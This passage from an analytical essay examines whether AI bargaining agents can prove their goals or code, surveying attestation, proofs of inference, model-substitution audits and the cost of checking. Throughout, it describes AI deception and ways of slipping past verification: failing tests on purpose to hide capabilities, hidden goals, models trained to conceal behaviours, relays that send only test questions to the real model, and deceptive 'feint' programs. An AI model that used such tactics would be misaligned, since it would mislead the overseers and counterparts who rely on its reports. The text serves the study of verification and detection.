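Economic theory usually leaves these problems out. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies a human designer who wants to use an AI agent without knowing its goals or abilities. It defines the agent's type as the actions it can take, its payoffs, its beliefs about the state of the world, and the kind of signal it will receive about that state. The agent learns its type, sends a report, gets a reply, sees its signal and then acts. The framework therefore assumes the first premise, that the agent knows its own goals.

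Its central rule is that an agent can hide capabilities but cannot fake them, so one type can claim to be another only if it can pass every test that the other can pass. For example, a model that knows Finnish can fail a Finnish test on purpose, but a model that does not know Finnish cannot pass it. Bergemann and colleagues describe this as a kind of hard evidence.

The designer has to decide how much freedom to give an agent whose goals may be biased away from hers. How much the rule helps her depends on how agents' ability relates to their bias. If more capable agents are less biased, she does as well as if she knew everything about them, because the badly biased agents cannot pass the tests that earn more freedom. If more capable agents are more biased, they can fail the tests on purpose, so she can do no better than allow every agent the same set of actions.

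The rule covers what an agent can do. Two equally able agents can pass the same tests even if their goals differ. In bargaining, such evidence might show that an agent has another supplier or enough money to wait, but not how long it is willing to wait.

Bergemann and colleagues suggest that an AI's preferences may be either the rewards that shaped it in training or a shorthand for choices consistent enough to look like the pursuit of a goal. In the second sense, an agent can have preferences it cannot describe, which weakens the case for assuming that it knows them. But the agent may not need to describe them. A report in their model selects a schedule of rewards, so an agent that reliably picked the schedule that suited it best would reveal its type by choosing. Atkinson and colleagues' model could make good choices before it could describe its preferences, though only between products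 like those it had trained on.

In *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, Tian (2026) lets the agent's type change over time, so the agent reports again as its goals or abilities shift. This suits an agent whose principal keeps sending new instructions, but Tian still assumes that at each date the agent has a type it could report truthfully.

### Inspectors who know the agent better

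Supporters of the transparency argument can reply that an agent does not need to know its goals if it can give someone else the access needed to discover them. In the example with a cut-off of 41, an agent that did not know its score would expect 50, the average, from an accurate inspection and 41 from silence, so it would accept any inspection that cost it less than about 9. Once these agents had accepted inspection, only agents with something to hide would remain silent, and unraveling would continue to the end.

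Some evidence suggests that outsiders can know a model better than it knows itself. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, a separate model given a record of the target's behavior predicted the target better than the target predicted itself from the same record (0.28 against 0.19). The average behavior of other models was a better predictor still (0.53), even though the target was not consulted. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) argues that a language model can contain information about its own errors that it cannot use when assessing itself. Atkinson and colleagues compared the internal components their models used to make choices with those they used to report preferences. The overlap was much greater in models whose reports were accurate, so an inspector might be able to judge a self-report without relying on its content.

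In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) went further and trained models to reveal their own behavior. They trained known behaviors into hundreds of copies of a model, then trained a small add-on that made each copy describe its own. In one family of models, copies without the add-on described their behavior less than 10% of the time. With it, the largest model did so 77% of the time. The team also tested the add-on on 56 models that other researchers had trained to hide a troubling behavior. An automated investigator identified the behavior in 59% of attempts with the add-on, against 53% with the next-best tool.

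Finding an agent's behaviors is easier than finding its goal. Shenoy and colleagues tested a model that had learned 52 behaviors in training, all serving a hidden goal of scoring well with the system that graded it. With the add-on, the model reported 16 of these behaviors, up from 2 without it, but it never stated the goal.

Tools that read a model's internal activity have limits too. Karvonen and colleagues gave three of them to a strong model and asked it to predict how a change to the prompt would alter another model's behavior. None led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone, although the same kinds of tool had helped to find behaviors that researchers had deliberately implanted. Running experiments was more informative. Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two of the code's parameters.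 An inspector with a copy of a bargaining agent could also experiment, by varying the offers and watching when the agent gives in, but would learn only about the situations it tested.

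## Whether the disclosed code is what actually runs

An inspector who experiments on a copy of a bargaining agent learns how the copy behaves. The argument's second premise is that the running agent will behave the same way.

Some bargainers would profit from disclosing one piece of code and running another. In the one-offer example, the seller lowers her price from 10 to 6 for a buyer who proves that his value is 6. Suppose his proof is his agent's prompt, which tells the agent never to pay more than 6. A buyer who values the good at 10 could show her the same prompt, run an agent with a different one, and save 4. If she cannot detect this, the prompt is no more credible than an unverified claim that his value is 6.

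Before she relies on a disclosed artifact, she needs answers to six questions:

1. Is it the agent's real code, or something the owner wrote for inspection?
2. Is it what is running now?
3. Will it still be running after the next update?
4. Do other copies or other agents act for the same owner?
5. Does it determine what the agent does once the owner adds a prompt, memory and tools?
6. Can a reader predict the agent's behavior from it?

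A bad answer to one of these can make good answers to the others useless.

### The true-copy objection

Clifton's essay, which proposes that AGIs let others inspect their copies, is part of a series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* When the series appeared online, a reader asked how anyone would know that a copy was genuine.

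The reply called this an important question and accepted that the case for optimism is somewhat overstated if it ignores the practical difficulties of verification. Many papers analyze games between programs that read each other's code, but the reply's writers knew of none that explains how one agent could get enough evidence that it has the other's actual code. They had assumed that AGIs might solve such problems in ways that people can't foresee, but they granted that AGIs might equally find unforeseen ways to deceive each other. They did not know whether smarter agents would improve more at deception or at detecting it.

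Other readers suggested that an AGI could let its counterpart read the code and weights directly on the device it was communicating from. But that device might hold a modified copy while a more powerful original ran elsewhere. Such access could also endanger an agent that had no other copies.

A digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, has a similar weakness. An agent that holds its own key can sign code it isn't running. Someone else therefore has to keep the key or run the server, and both sides have to trust them.

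### What an attestation proves

Some computer chips can serve as the trusted party. They have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that runs a program in isolation from the rest of the machine. *AI Identity* (2026), which covers standards for identifying AI agents, explains that this shields the program even from the machine's owner. The chip can also issue an attestation, a signed statement about which program it has loaded. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes this as proof, for someone who cannot inspect the machine, that the expected program is running.

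When the program loads, the hardware computes the program's hash, a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the program, and signs it with a key that the owner cannot extract. The seller computes the hash of the code she has inspected and compares the two. If they match, and the chip's protection holds, she knows that this machine has loaded the code she inspected.

How much the seller learns depends on what the hash covers. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) warns that an agent can present valid identity credentials while running a compromised model. It describes attesting an entire virtual machine, including the model's weights and the software around them. If the hash covers only the weights, a buyer can change the price limit in the prompt and the attestation will still match.

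*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes checking three things before each run: the model, the code of its approved tools, and a hash of its system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before any conversation. If any differs from the approved version, the agent does not run. The researchers tested this design in a simulation that did not measure the host machine or produce signed reports. The design also does not recheck agents that a request reaches later, in another office or organization. A buyer's agent could pass every check and then forward each offer to an unchecked agent that makes the decisions.

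*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that an attestation identifies a piece of code, so if the owner keeps the code secret, the attestation cannot by itself show the counterpart that the agent won't pay more than 6. A zero-knowledge proof can establish that secret code has some property without revealing anything else about it, but the owner may be running different code. The survey proposes combining the tools. An audit establishes the property and records the hash of the code it examined, and the counterpart then checks that the running program has the same hash.

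### What a proof of inference proves

A proof of inference is a cryptographic proof that a given model produced a given output from a given input. The model's owner first publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the weights without revealing them, and then attaches a proof to each output. According to *AI Identity*, attestation concerns the code in an environment, whereas SVIP, a proof-of-inference method, ties a specific output to a specific model.

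Such proofs would catch a buyer who showed the seller one model and negotiated with another, because he could not prove that the model he had shown her wrote the messages. They would catch a buyer who used the right model with a different prompt only if the seller could also check that the input contained the prompt she had seen and nothing that overrode it.

Language models usually pick each word partly by chance, so the same input can produce many different replies. An owner could generate fifty, each with a valid proof, and send the one he liked best. To prevent this, the two sides would have to fix the source of randomness before the owner saw any replies. The proof also does not cover what happens after the model writes its output. The model may really have written "I accept" even if the owner's payment system never pays.

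The table sets out what each tool can establish. How much the proofs cost to produce is a separate matter.

| Question | Attestation | Proof of inference |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the real code? | Yes, if its hash matches the signed one | Yes for the weights, if they match the commitment |
| Is it running now? | Yes, on the attested machine | Yes, for each output that carries a proof |
| Will it survive an update? | Needs a new attestation | Needs a proof for each later output |
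| Do other copies exist? | No information | No information |
| Does it determine behavior? | Only as far as the hash covers the prompt, memory and tools | Only for the input in the proof |
| Can a reader predict behavior? | No information | No information |

### Updates and other copies

A bargain may take months to carry out, but an attestation made at the start describes only what the machine loaded then. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) cites Kil and colleagues, who argued that attestation has to cover how a program behaves as it runs as well as its state at startup. The paper's own system, AEGIS, attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from the job it is authorized to do. This can expose a breach, but someone has to specify in advance which actions count as one.

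Agents with memory make the problem worse, because they can change without an update. Each conversation may add notes that the model reads before the next one, so the same weights and code can produce a softer or tougher negotiator a month later. The seller could ask for a fresh attestation that covers the memory before each step of the deal. Or the two sides could agree on a program that accepts only certain kinds of update, and attest that program.

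Other copies are harder to deal with. One reader who questioned the copying proposal noted that a counterpart might have to track every copy of an AGI, including offline ones that would start up on some trigger. The same problem arises in a simple sale. Suppose a buyer who values the good at 10 sends an agent that provably cannot pay more than 6. If the seller refuses, the buyer sends a second agent, under another name, that can pay 10, so the first agent's limit does not bind him.

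*Who Governs the Machine?* describes a platform that puts several agents into one protected virtual machine and attests them together. The attestation shows what the agents inside are, but cannot show that the owner has no others outside. The seller would need a safeguard outside the machine, such as a register that ties each agent to a legal person, or a contract that makes the owner responsible for all their agents.

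### Do providers run the model they sell?

Attestations and proofs of inference both require the owner's cooperation. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CertClaim* that customers of AI services usually don't get it. These customers can only send questions and judge whether the answers look right. The market for access to language models therefore shows what happens when people sell a named model that buyers cannot inspect.

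*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) formalizes the problem of a provider that charges for one model but secretly runs a cheaper one, when the customer can see neither the weights nor the servers. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) describes how resellers that pass requests on to models may also cut prompts short.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without disclosing where they get it. They found 17 such services, which 187 research papers had used. They fingerprinted three of them by comparing their answers to a fixed set of questions with those of known models. Of 24 endpoints, each offering one model through one service, 11 failed this test, and another 3 deviated noticeably from the official model. Two endpoints sold as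 OpenAI's GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

Chance errors don't explain so many failures. When the researchers tested endpoints running known models, the fingerprint test wrongly flagged an endpoint 3% of the time, a rate that would produce fewer than one false positive in 24. They treat a match with another model as evidence of substitution, not proof, and don't extend the result to the 14 services they did not test. They also note that a service that passes once may switch models later.

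Passing the test did not guarantee the right behavior either. The fingerprint test correctly identified Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three services, but the official model answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly, while the three services answered about 37% correctly. The researchers could not establish why. A counterpart in a negotiation could therefore confirm that an agent runs the disclosed model and still find that it performs much worse than the agent it inspected.

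### The same model in a different setting

Lu and colleagues explain why such tests are unreliable. A company that sells a coding agent can still be running the model it advertises after changing its system prompt, its sampling settings or its reasoning mode, which determines whether the model works through a problem before answering. The researchers set up services that ran the open model Qwen3.5-27B in nine legitimate configurations and applied six published auditing methods. Every method wrongly flagged the service in at least one configuration, and three flagged it in every audit when reasoning was switched off.

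One of the six was KBF, which uses the mistakes that a model repeatedly makes at the edge of its knowledge. *KBF* (2026), the paper that introduced it, reported that it caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money and rejected none of 16 honest controls. But Lu and colleagues found that it flagged an honest service in 67.5% of audits when the service used the model's ordinary reasoning settings. *AgentProv* (2026) had already reported that a provider's system prompt can make tests of a model's text flag an honest provider, and proposed testing the model's choice of tools instead. That method also failed in some configurations.

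Lu and colleagues then measured how far each change moved the agent's behavior from its default. Three legitimate configuration changes moved it by 4.6 to 13.5 units, more than any of three altered versions of the weights, which moved it by 1.7 to 3.1. Someone had edited one of the altered versions so that it no longer refused harmful requests. A buyer of coding help might not notice this change, but someone relying on the model to refuse such requests would.

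This is the best evidence on the fifth question, and it is bad for an agent that discloses only its weights. For a bargaining agent, the prompt may matter more than the weights. Even the system that runs the model can make a detectable difference. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared pairs of providers offering the same model and could tell them apart in 14 of 15 cases. They attribute this to differences in numerical precision and in the low-level code that does the calculations.

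Lu and colleagues address this by including the permitted configurations in the claim. Their method, CertClaim, accepts a service only if a single permitted configuration explains all the evidence. When they judged honest Qwen services against the default configuration alone, they falsely accused 68.6% of them. Judging the same evidence against all nine configurations cut this to 1.4%. A bargaining agent could similarly disclose its weights together with a list of the prompts, memory and tools that its owner may use with them. But a longer list makes the disclosure less informative, because the seller has to be willing to deal with even the worst agent on it.

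### Switching for one message

A provider could send only a random tenth of requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, notes that no single response reveals this. With 200 requests, versions of two earlier tests that allowed for legitimate configurations never detected it. The company's own method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting, where the substitute was the developer's previous release of the model, the method never detected the substitution, even with 400 requests.

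At that rate, a negotiation of 20 messages would have an 88% chance of containing at least one from the substitute. That assumes random switching, but a bargainer would choose when to switch. He could use the inspected agent for the small talk and another for the final offer, in which case even hundreds of harmless messages would give no evidence of which agent made the offer. A proof of inference for the final offer would show whether it came from the inspected agent.

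Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, consider a reseller that recognizes test questions and sends only those to the advertised model. They stress that an audit using test questions examines a model's behavior, not its weights, so it cannot distinguish a substituted model from a hidden prompt or an added tool. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite researchers who trained a weaker model to pass fingerprint tests as a stronger one.

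Still, the seller doesn't need a perfect check. In the earlier sale, 70% of buyers value the good at 10 and the rest at 6. Suppose all buyers show a prompt with a limit of 6, and the seller asks 10 of anyone she catches with a forgery. Buyers who value the good at 10 will all forge, because if caught they pay 10, which they would have paid anyway. The seller does best to ask 6 of those who pass the check as long as no more than 60% of them value the good at 10. Catching about 36% of forgeries is enough to meet this condition, and every worthwhile sale then goes through.

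False accusations do more damage here. If the seller wrongly accuses a buyer with a value of 6, that buyer faces a price of 10 and leaves. If she wrongly accused 68.6% of honest buyers, even a check that caught every forgery would recover less than a third of the gains lost to secrecy.

### Programs that surprise their readers

Even if the first five answers are satisfactory and the seller has the exact code that will run, she still has to work out what it will do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, show that this can be hard even for programs a few lines long. In their examples, two programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma after each receives a true copy of the other's code.

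The first program searches all possible proofs up to some length and cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. The second defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

One might expect two copies of the trusting program to cooperate and two copies of the suspicious one to defect. To prove what the other will do, each copy seems to need a proof about what the other can prove about it, and so on without end. The search for a proof should then fail, and each program should fall back on its default. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two copies of the suspicious program would do. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the programs would defect.

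In fact, if the programs can search for long enough proofs, the two suspicious ones cooperate and the two trusting ones defect. The reason is a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements that refer to their own provability. For the suspicious pair, it works roughly like this:

1. Take the sentence "If the programs can verify this sentence, they will both cooperate."
2. Suppose they verify it. They can also verify that they have done so, and it follows that both will cooperate.
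3. Each program has now found the proof of cooperation that it was looking for, so it cooperates.
4. Verifying the sentence therefore leads to cooperation, which is what the sentence states, so the sentence is true.
5. Steps 2 to 4 are themselves a proof of the sentence. The programs can find it, so they cooperate.

The same reasoning, with "defect" in place of "cooperate", shows that both programs in the trusting pair defect. A proof of defection makes each program defect, which makes the proof correct.

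Small details of the code, such as the limit on proof length, can also change what a program does. A trusting program that may search only proofs of up to ten characters will cooperate with an opponent that always defects, because no proof of the opponent's defection is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a suspicious program exploits a trusting one, but they have not been able to prove it.

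These programs are hard to predict because each one's choice depends on its reasoning about the other. A program that ignored its opponent would be much easier to predict, but a good negotiator has to respond to the other side, and an agent that inspects its counterpart before deciding is hard to predict for the same reason. Critch and colleagues also draw an encouraging lesson from the suspicious program. It never cooperates with an opponent that defects, but it does cooperate with a wide range of opponents whose cooperation is easy to verify, which gives other agents a reason to be readable.

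### Language models that read code

Language models can now do some of this reading. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. It was still right 84% of the time when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it was not just recognizing famous strategies by name. Models did significantly worse on programs that make random choices.

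An error rate of one in eight is high for a yes-or-no question about the simplest possible opponent, though newer models may do better. A language model also chooses its words partly at random, and its weights are far harder to read than any of these programs.

The researchers then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other over ten stages. Before each new stage, an agent could read the program its opponent had used in the previous one. The researchers told some agents to maximize their own score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Only the deceptive agents wrote a significant number of "feints", programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead a reader, but they did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation of which type would spread through a population, honest and deceptive agents could each become established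 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a second game, about collecting coins on a grid, the agents told only to maximize their score took over.

The programs themselves examined their opponents' code most in the first stage. After that, they relied more on how the opponent had behaved.

All of this happened under rules that settle the first two questions in advance. The referee takes each player's program, shows it to the other program and runs it, so nobody can submit one program and play another. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner list this perfect transparency among the limitations of their study. Their results therefore show what agents do when the disclosed code is true, and give no evidence that agents outside such a game could tell whether it was.

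### Designs that a reader can check

In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, no method of reading code can determine, for every program, whether it will ever offer more than 6.

This is because, for any program P, one can write an agent that runs P and then offers 7 if P finishes. This agent breaks the limit exactly when P finishes. A method that could check every agent could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be impossible.

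The theorem rules out only methods that must work on every program. An inspector may still answer "I can't tell" and refuse to deal, and an agent that wants a deal can choose a design that is easy to judge. The theorem also doesn't apply to programs that always stop and accept only a limited range of inputs, because in principle someone could test every input. A language model with a fixed limit on how much it reads and writes is such a program. But testing every input is impractical, since a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces allows 10^50 messages of only ten pieces.

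A better approach is for the owner to place a short program between the language model and the outside world to block any offer above 6. The limit then holds whatever the model does, and the seller needs to read only a few lines of code. The attestation must cover those lines, and the agent must have no other way to make a binding offer. This setup also protects the seller against hidden behaviors in the model, some of which may be impossible to detect by inspecting its weights.

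However, this works only for properties simple enough to write down as a rule. "Never pays more than 6" is easy to write down, but "bargains in good faith" is not. The seller also learns only what the agent can do, not what the good is worth to the buyer. A buyer who values it at 10 could install the same limit to get a better price, so the seller could verify the limit and still not know the buyer's valuation.

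## What it costs to check a disclosure

The third premise of the transparency argument is that checking an AI agent's evidence costs little compared with what the deal is worth. The sellers in Grossman's and Milgrom's models could prove the quality of their goods at almost no cost. In the earlier example, where proof cost 6, a seller whose good was worth 20 kept quiet.

The agent's owner has to produce evidence for the disclosure, and may first have to redesign the agent to make this possible. The counterpart then has to check the evidence. If producing it costs the owner too much, there will be nothing to check. The cost of checking affects how much deception remains.

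### Proofs of inference

Producing a proof of inference takes far more computing than producing the output it covers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives several reasons. AI chips work best with 8- or 16-bit numbers, while proofs use whole numbers of 31 to about 256 bits. The prover must also account for every intermediate value in the model's calculation, and these can take up far more memory than the model itself. The checker avoids most of this work because random challenges can expose an error anywhere in the calculation.

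Proofs have become much faster. *TopLoc* (2025) put the time to prove a reply of 2,000 tokens, the word-pieces that models read and write, at about 23 days, plus 18 days to check it. Two systems from late 2026 take seconds or minutes on a single graphics processor (GPU). Solberg's *Sable* (2026) measured a prover for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32.5 billion parameters. Anthropic's FlashProve works on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. The table's FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) and Solberg's comparison of the two systems.

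| | Sable, short text | Sable, long text | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 4,096 | 16,384 | 1,024 |
| Time to prove | 92.5 s | 398 s | about 9 s each, in batches of 24 |
| Time to check, on one processor core | 18.8 s | 40.2 s | about 21 s |
| Size of the proof | 135 MiB | 346 MiB | 19 MB |
| GPU time compared with ordinary use | 50 times | 41 times | 72 to 94 times |

Each system is compared with a different way of running the model, so the last row is only a rough guide. Solberg puts Sable's overhead at about 90 times when compared with a faster standard engine. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same Llama model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

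The two systems also prove different things. Sable covers every token of a reply and the point at which the model stopped. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out that FlashProve checks only one token by default, and that a reply someone has cut short passes as complete. In a negotiation, someone could cut "I accept if delivery is free" to "I accept". However, FlashProve hides the model's weights, while each Sable proof leaks a little information about them, enough to reveal them after about 19,000 proofs. Sable therefore suits open models, whose weights anyone can download.

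### Redesigning the agent

Neither system proves what a provider ordinarily runs. Language models normally calculate with rounded numbers, and the result can depend on the software and the order of the additions. A proof needs a single correct result, so Solberg converted each model to whole-number arithmetic with fixed rounding rules. FlashProve also uses whole numbers and, according to Infobae, covers only replies generated without random choices, in conversations of up to 1,024 tokens, which is short for a negotiation.

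The conversion made Solberg's models slightly worse. Qwen2.5-32B's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 83.2% to 81.8%. Conversion also changed how Qwen3-32B answered 1,319 school mathematics problems. It opened 527 answers in a rambling step-by-step style, up from 92 before. An inspector who had studied the original agent would still have to test the converted one, because the converted agent does the bargaining.

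*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid conversion by proving that each step of an ordinary calculation stayed within a permitted rounding error. The preprint reports 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. It has a single author and its secrecy proof is incomplete, so it is weak evidence that providers will soon be able to produce proofs for unmodified models.

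### Attestation

Attestation slows the model much less, because the chip runs it as usual inside a protected area. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that this reduced inference speed by 1–3% with well-configured software and by 30–40% with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. On an older chip, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a 4–8% drop in the amount of text generated, and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that users waited 21–30% longer for replies.

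Even the worst of these figures is small compared with the cost of a proof. Solberg's converted model needs 1.86 seconds of GPU time to handle 4,096 tokens, which costs about 0.13 cents at $2.50 an hour. A 40% penalty would add 0.05 cents, while a proof costs 6.4 cents. But as Xia and colleagues note, the counterpart then has to trust the chip's maker and the design of the protected area.

### A small purchase and a large contract

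Evidence is worth at most the gain that would be lost to secrecy, which is usually much less than the price of the good. In the one-offer example, secrecy destroyed about a fifth of the possible gains. The kilogram of rice in the earlier sale was worth $2 to the buyer and $1 to the seller, so the sale offered a total gain of $1. Evidence that prevented a similar loss would be worth about 20 cents. Three proofs at 6.4 cents each would use up nearly all of this. Proving ten messages would cost 64 cents and take a quarter of an hour. Attestation would use up almost none of the 20 cents.

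For a supply contract with $1 million of possible gains, the same fifth is $200,000, which would pay for about three million proofs. Computing costs are then trivial, and the parties would probably spend far more paying people to read the code and test the agent.

### Why some deception survives

Even a small cost of checking matters, because a receiver who expects honesty has no reason to check. Suppose an agent makes a claim about itself, and the receiver can check it with perfect accuracy at a cost of 1. If the receiver accepts a false claim, the receiver loses 20 and the claimant gains 4. If the receiver detects a false claim, the claimant loses 1. An honest claim gains the claimant nothing.

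If the receiver checked every claim, nobody would lie. But a receiver that always found claims honest would be paying 1 each time to learn nothing, and would do better to stop. Once it stopped, every claimant would gain by lying, and checking would be worthwhile again. In equilibrium, each side therefore has to be unpredictable:

- The receiver checks a share *c* of claims, just enough that lying gains nothing on average. This requires 4 × (1 − *c*) − 1 × *c* = 0, so *c* is 4/5.
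- Claimants lie in a share *q* of cases, just enough that a check is worth its cost. This requires 20 × *q* = 1, so *q* is 1/20.

One claim in twenty is false, and the receiver checks four claims in five, so it accepts one false claim in every hundred it receives.

The share of false claims equals the cost of checking divided by the loss from accepting a false claim, so some deception remains whenever checking costs anything. If the cost falls from 1 to 0.1, the share of false claims falls from one in 20 to one in 200. The receiver still checks four claims in five, because how often it checks depends on the claimant's gains and losses. Harsher penalties reduce checking but leave the share of false claims unchanged. If checking still costs 1 and the penalty for a detected lie rises from 1 to 16, the receiver checks only one claim in five, and one in 20 is still false.

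Little deception remains when a machine can check the claims. Checking one of Solberg's shorter proofs takes 18.8 seconds on one processor core. Even at the GPU's hourly price, that would cost 1.3 cents, so if accepting a false claim cost the receiver $4, about one claim in 300 would be false. But cheaper proofs would not help with facts they don't cover, such as whether the owner runs other copies of the agent.

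*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that takes much less computation but may miss some cheating. The server first commits to all the internal values of its calculation, so that it cannot change them later. The client picks a random output value and checks it against the values used to compute it. It then picks one of those at random and repeats the check until it reaches the input. The server's work takes milliseconds instead of minutes. The security argument covers servers that run a substantially different model, so a bargainer who had altered his agent only slightly might go undetected.

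Suppose each random path exposes half of all false claims. If one path is checked for every claim, lying still pays, because a liar can expect to gain 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Three independent paths would expose 7/8 of false claims, more than the 4/5 needed to make lying unprofitable. One path would be enough if the penalty for a detected lie were above 4. Anchuri and colleagues accordingly recommend their method for repeated audits and for servers that face penalties.

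### Promises, reputation and shared verifiers

The receiver would do better if it could commit to keep checking. If it committed to checking 81% of claims, a liar would lose 0.05 on average, so nobody would lie. The receiver would lose an average of 0.81 per claim, compared with 1 in the earlier equilibrium. With commitment, harsher penalties help too. If the penalty for a detected lie is 16, checking 21% of claims is enough to deter lying.

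The receiver needs a commitment device, a binding rule that fixes its action in advance, because each check will look wasteful when the time comes to do it. A program could use a public random draw to select the claims to check, and block the deal until they had been checked. The claimant could then see that the receiver had kept its promise.

Reputation can have a similar effect. If claimants can see how often a receiver has checked, the receiver has a reason to keep checking, because its record discourages later claimants from lying. A claimant that wants future business also loses more if it is caught lying. But an owner who can discard an exposed agent and start another under a new name has little reputation to lose.

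Receivers can also share the cost of a check. If a hundred of them face the same claim and each would lose 20 by accepting a false one, a single check protects them against a total loss of 2,000. A verifier acting for all of them would leave only one claim in 2,000 false. Proofs of inference suit this arrangement because any receiver can repeat the check instead of trusting the verifier. Anchuri and colleagues also describe a referee that finds the honest server when two servers give different answers and at least one is honest. The number of steps it needs grows only with the logarithm of the model's size.

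Each receiver would like the others to pay for verification. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes a similar problem among people who use AI. Each person may sensibly rely on its answers, but together they lower shared standards of knowledge. Hila argues that shared norms and institutions can ease the problem. This is only an analogy for bargaining agents, but a marketplace could similarly charge every participant for verification.

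### Facts that cannot be compressed

A limit such as "never pays more than 6" is easy to check partly because one short line determines how the agent responds to every possible price. A complex agent's willingness to fight may have no such summary. In that case, as Clifton warned, a counterpart would have to simulate the agent.

Suppose an agent's decision to fight depends on 20 yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether it has an ally or faces a deadline. The agent can disclose a short formula if one covers every combination, but if each combination has its own unrelated answer, there are about a million answers to find. One 4,096-token run of Solberg's model costs 0.13 cents, so finding them all with one run each would cost about $1,400. With 30 circumstances it would cost $1.4 million, and with 40, $1.4 billion. If computing became ten times cheaper, the same budget would cover only about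 three more circumstances.

A counterpart may not need to know what the agent would do in every circumstance. A thousand random simulations, costing just over a dollar, would usually estimate how often the agent fights to within about three percentage points. That could be accurate enough for a settlement. In Goldstein's example of a war that destroys a fifth of the prize, both sides can overestimate their chances of winning by ten points and still prefer an equal split to fighting. But random simulations would probably miss a circumstance that arises once in a million cases, and a real crisis may be such a case.

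Even with proofs, someone still has to run the simulations. An agent could run them itself and prove the results, but a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation it covers. A counterpart that had the weights would do better to rerun the simulations, unless dozens of others wanted the same results.

Clifton suggests that willingness to fight may be incompressible but does not show that it is. An agent could also avoid the problem by adopting a simple rule, such as accepting any settlement that gives it at least 40% of the prize, and proving that the rule binds it. Its counterpart would then not need to know what the agent would have done without the rule. But the agent would lose the freedom to respond to unforeseen circumstances, and it might have to redesign itself before it could bind itself this way.

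### Falling behind a rival

Clifton thinks rivalry could deter agents from redesigning themselves because redesign takes time as well as money. Suppose two AI systems each double in strength every six months, and each one's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined strength. War would again destroy a fifth of the prize. Suppose also that one system can become transparent by pausing its growth for three months and, generously, that this alone would remove any risk of war.

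If neither pauses, each gets half the prize in peace and expects 0.4 from war. If one pauses, its rival becomes 1.41 times as strong. The transparent system would then win a war 41% of the time and expect 0.33 from fighting. If the two sides split the savings from peace equally, it gets 0.43. Pausing alone is therefore worthwhile only if the risk of war would otherwise exceed about 69%. The rival gets 0.57, more than the 0.5 it would get by pausing too, so each system would prefer that the other pause alone.

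If both paused together, neither would fall behind, and both would gain from removing the risk of war. But before either was transparent, each would have to check that the other had paused.

If the pause for redesign took one week instead of three months, it would be worthwhile whenever the risk of war was above about 5%. Developers could also avoid the pause by building agents for inspection from the start. But they face competitors too, and Solberg's converted model generated text at 79% of the speed of an ordinary 8-bit version when serving 32 conversations at once. A provider that proved every reply with FlashProve would need more than 70 times as much GPU time as one that proved nothing.

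## How revealing information weakens a bargainer

Even if proofs took no resources to produce, an agent would withhold them if showing them left it worse off. The fourth premise of the transparency argument requires that the agent gain from showing them, and whether it does depends on how the two sides divide the surplus once they know the facts.

### The discloser's share

In the one-offer example, the seller asks 10 of a silent buyer, whose value may be 10 or only 6. Suppose a buyer who proves his value keeps a share *b* of the gains. A sale to the low-value buyer creates a gain of 6, so he gets 6*b* by proving his value. If he stays silent, he gets nothing, because he won't pay 10. He therefore discloses only if 6*b* is more than the expense of the proof plus any harm from others knowing his value.

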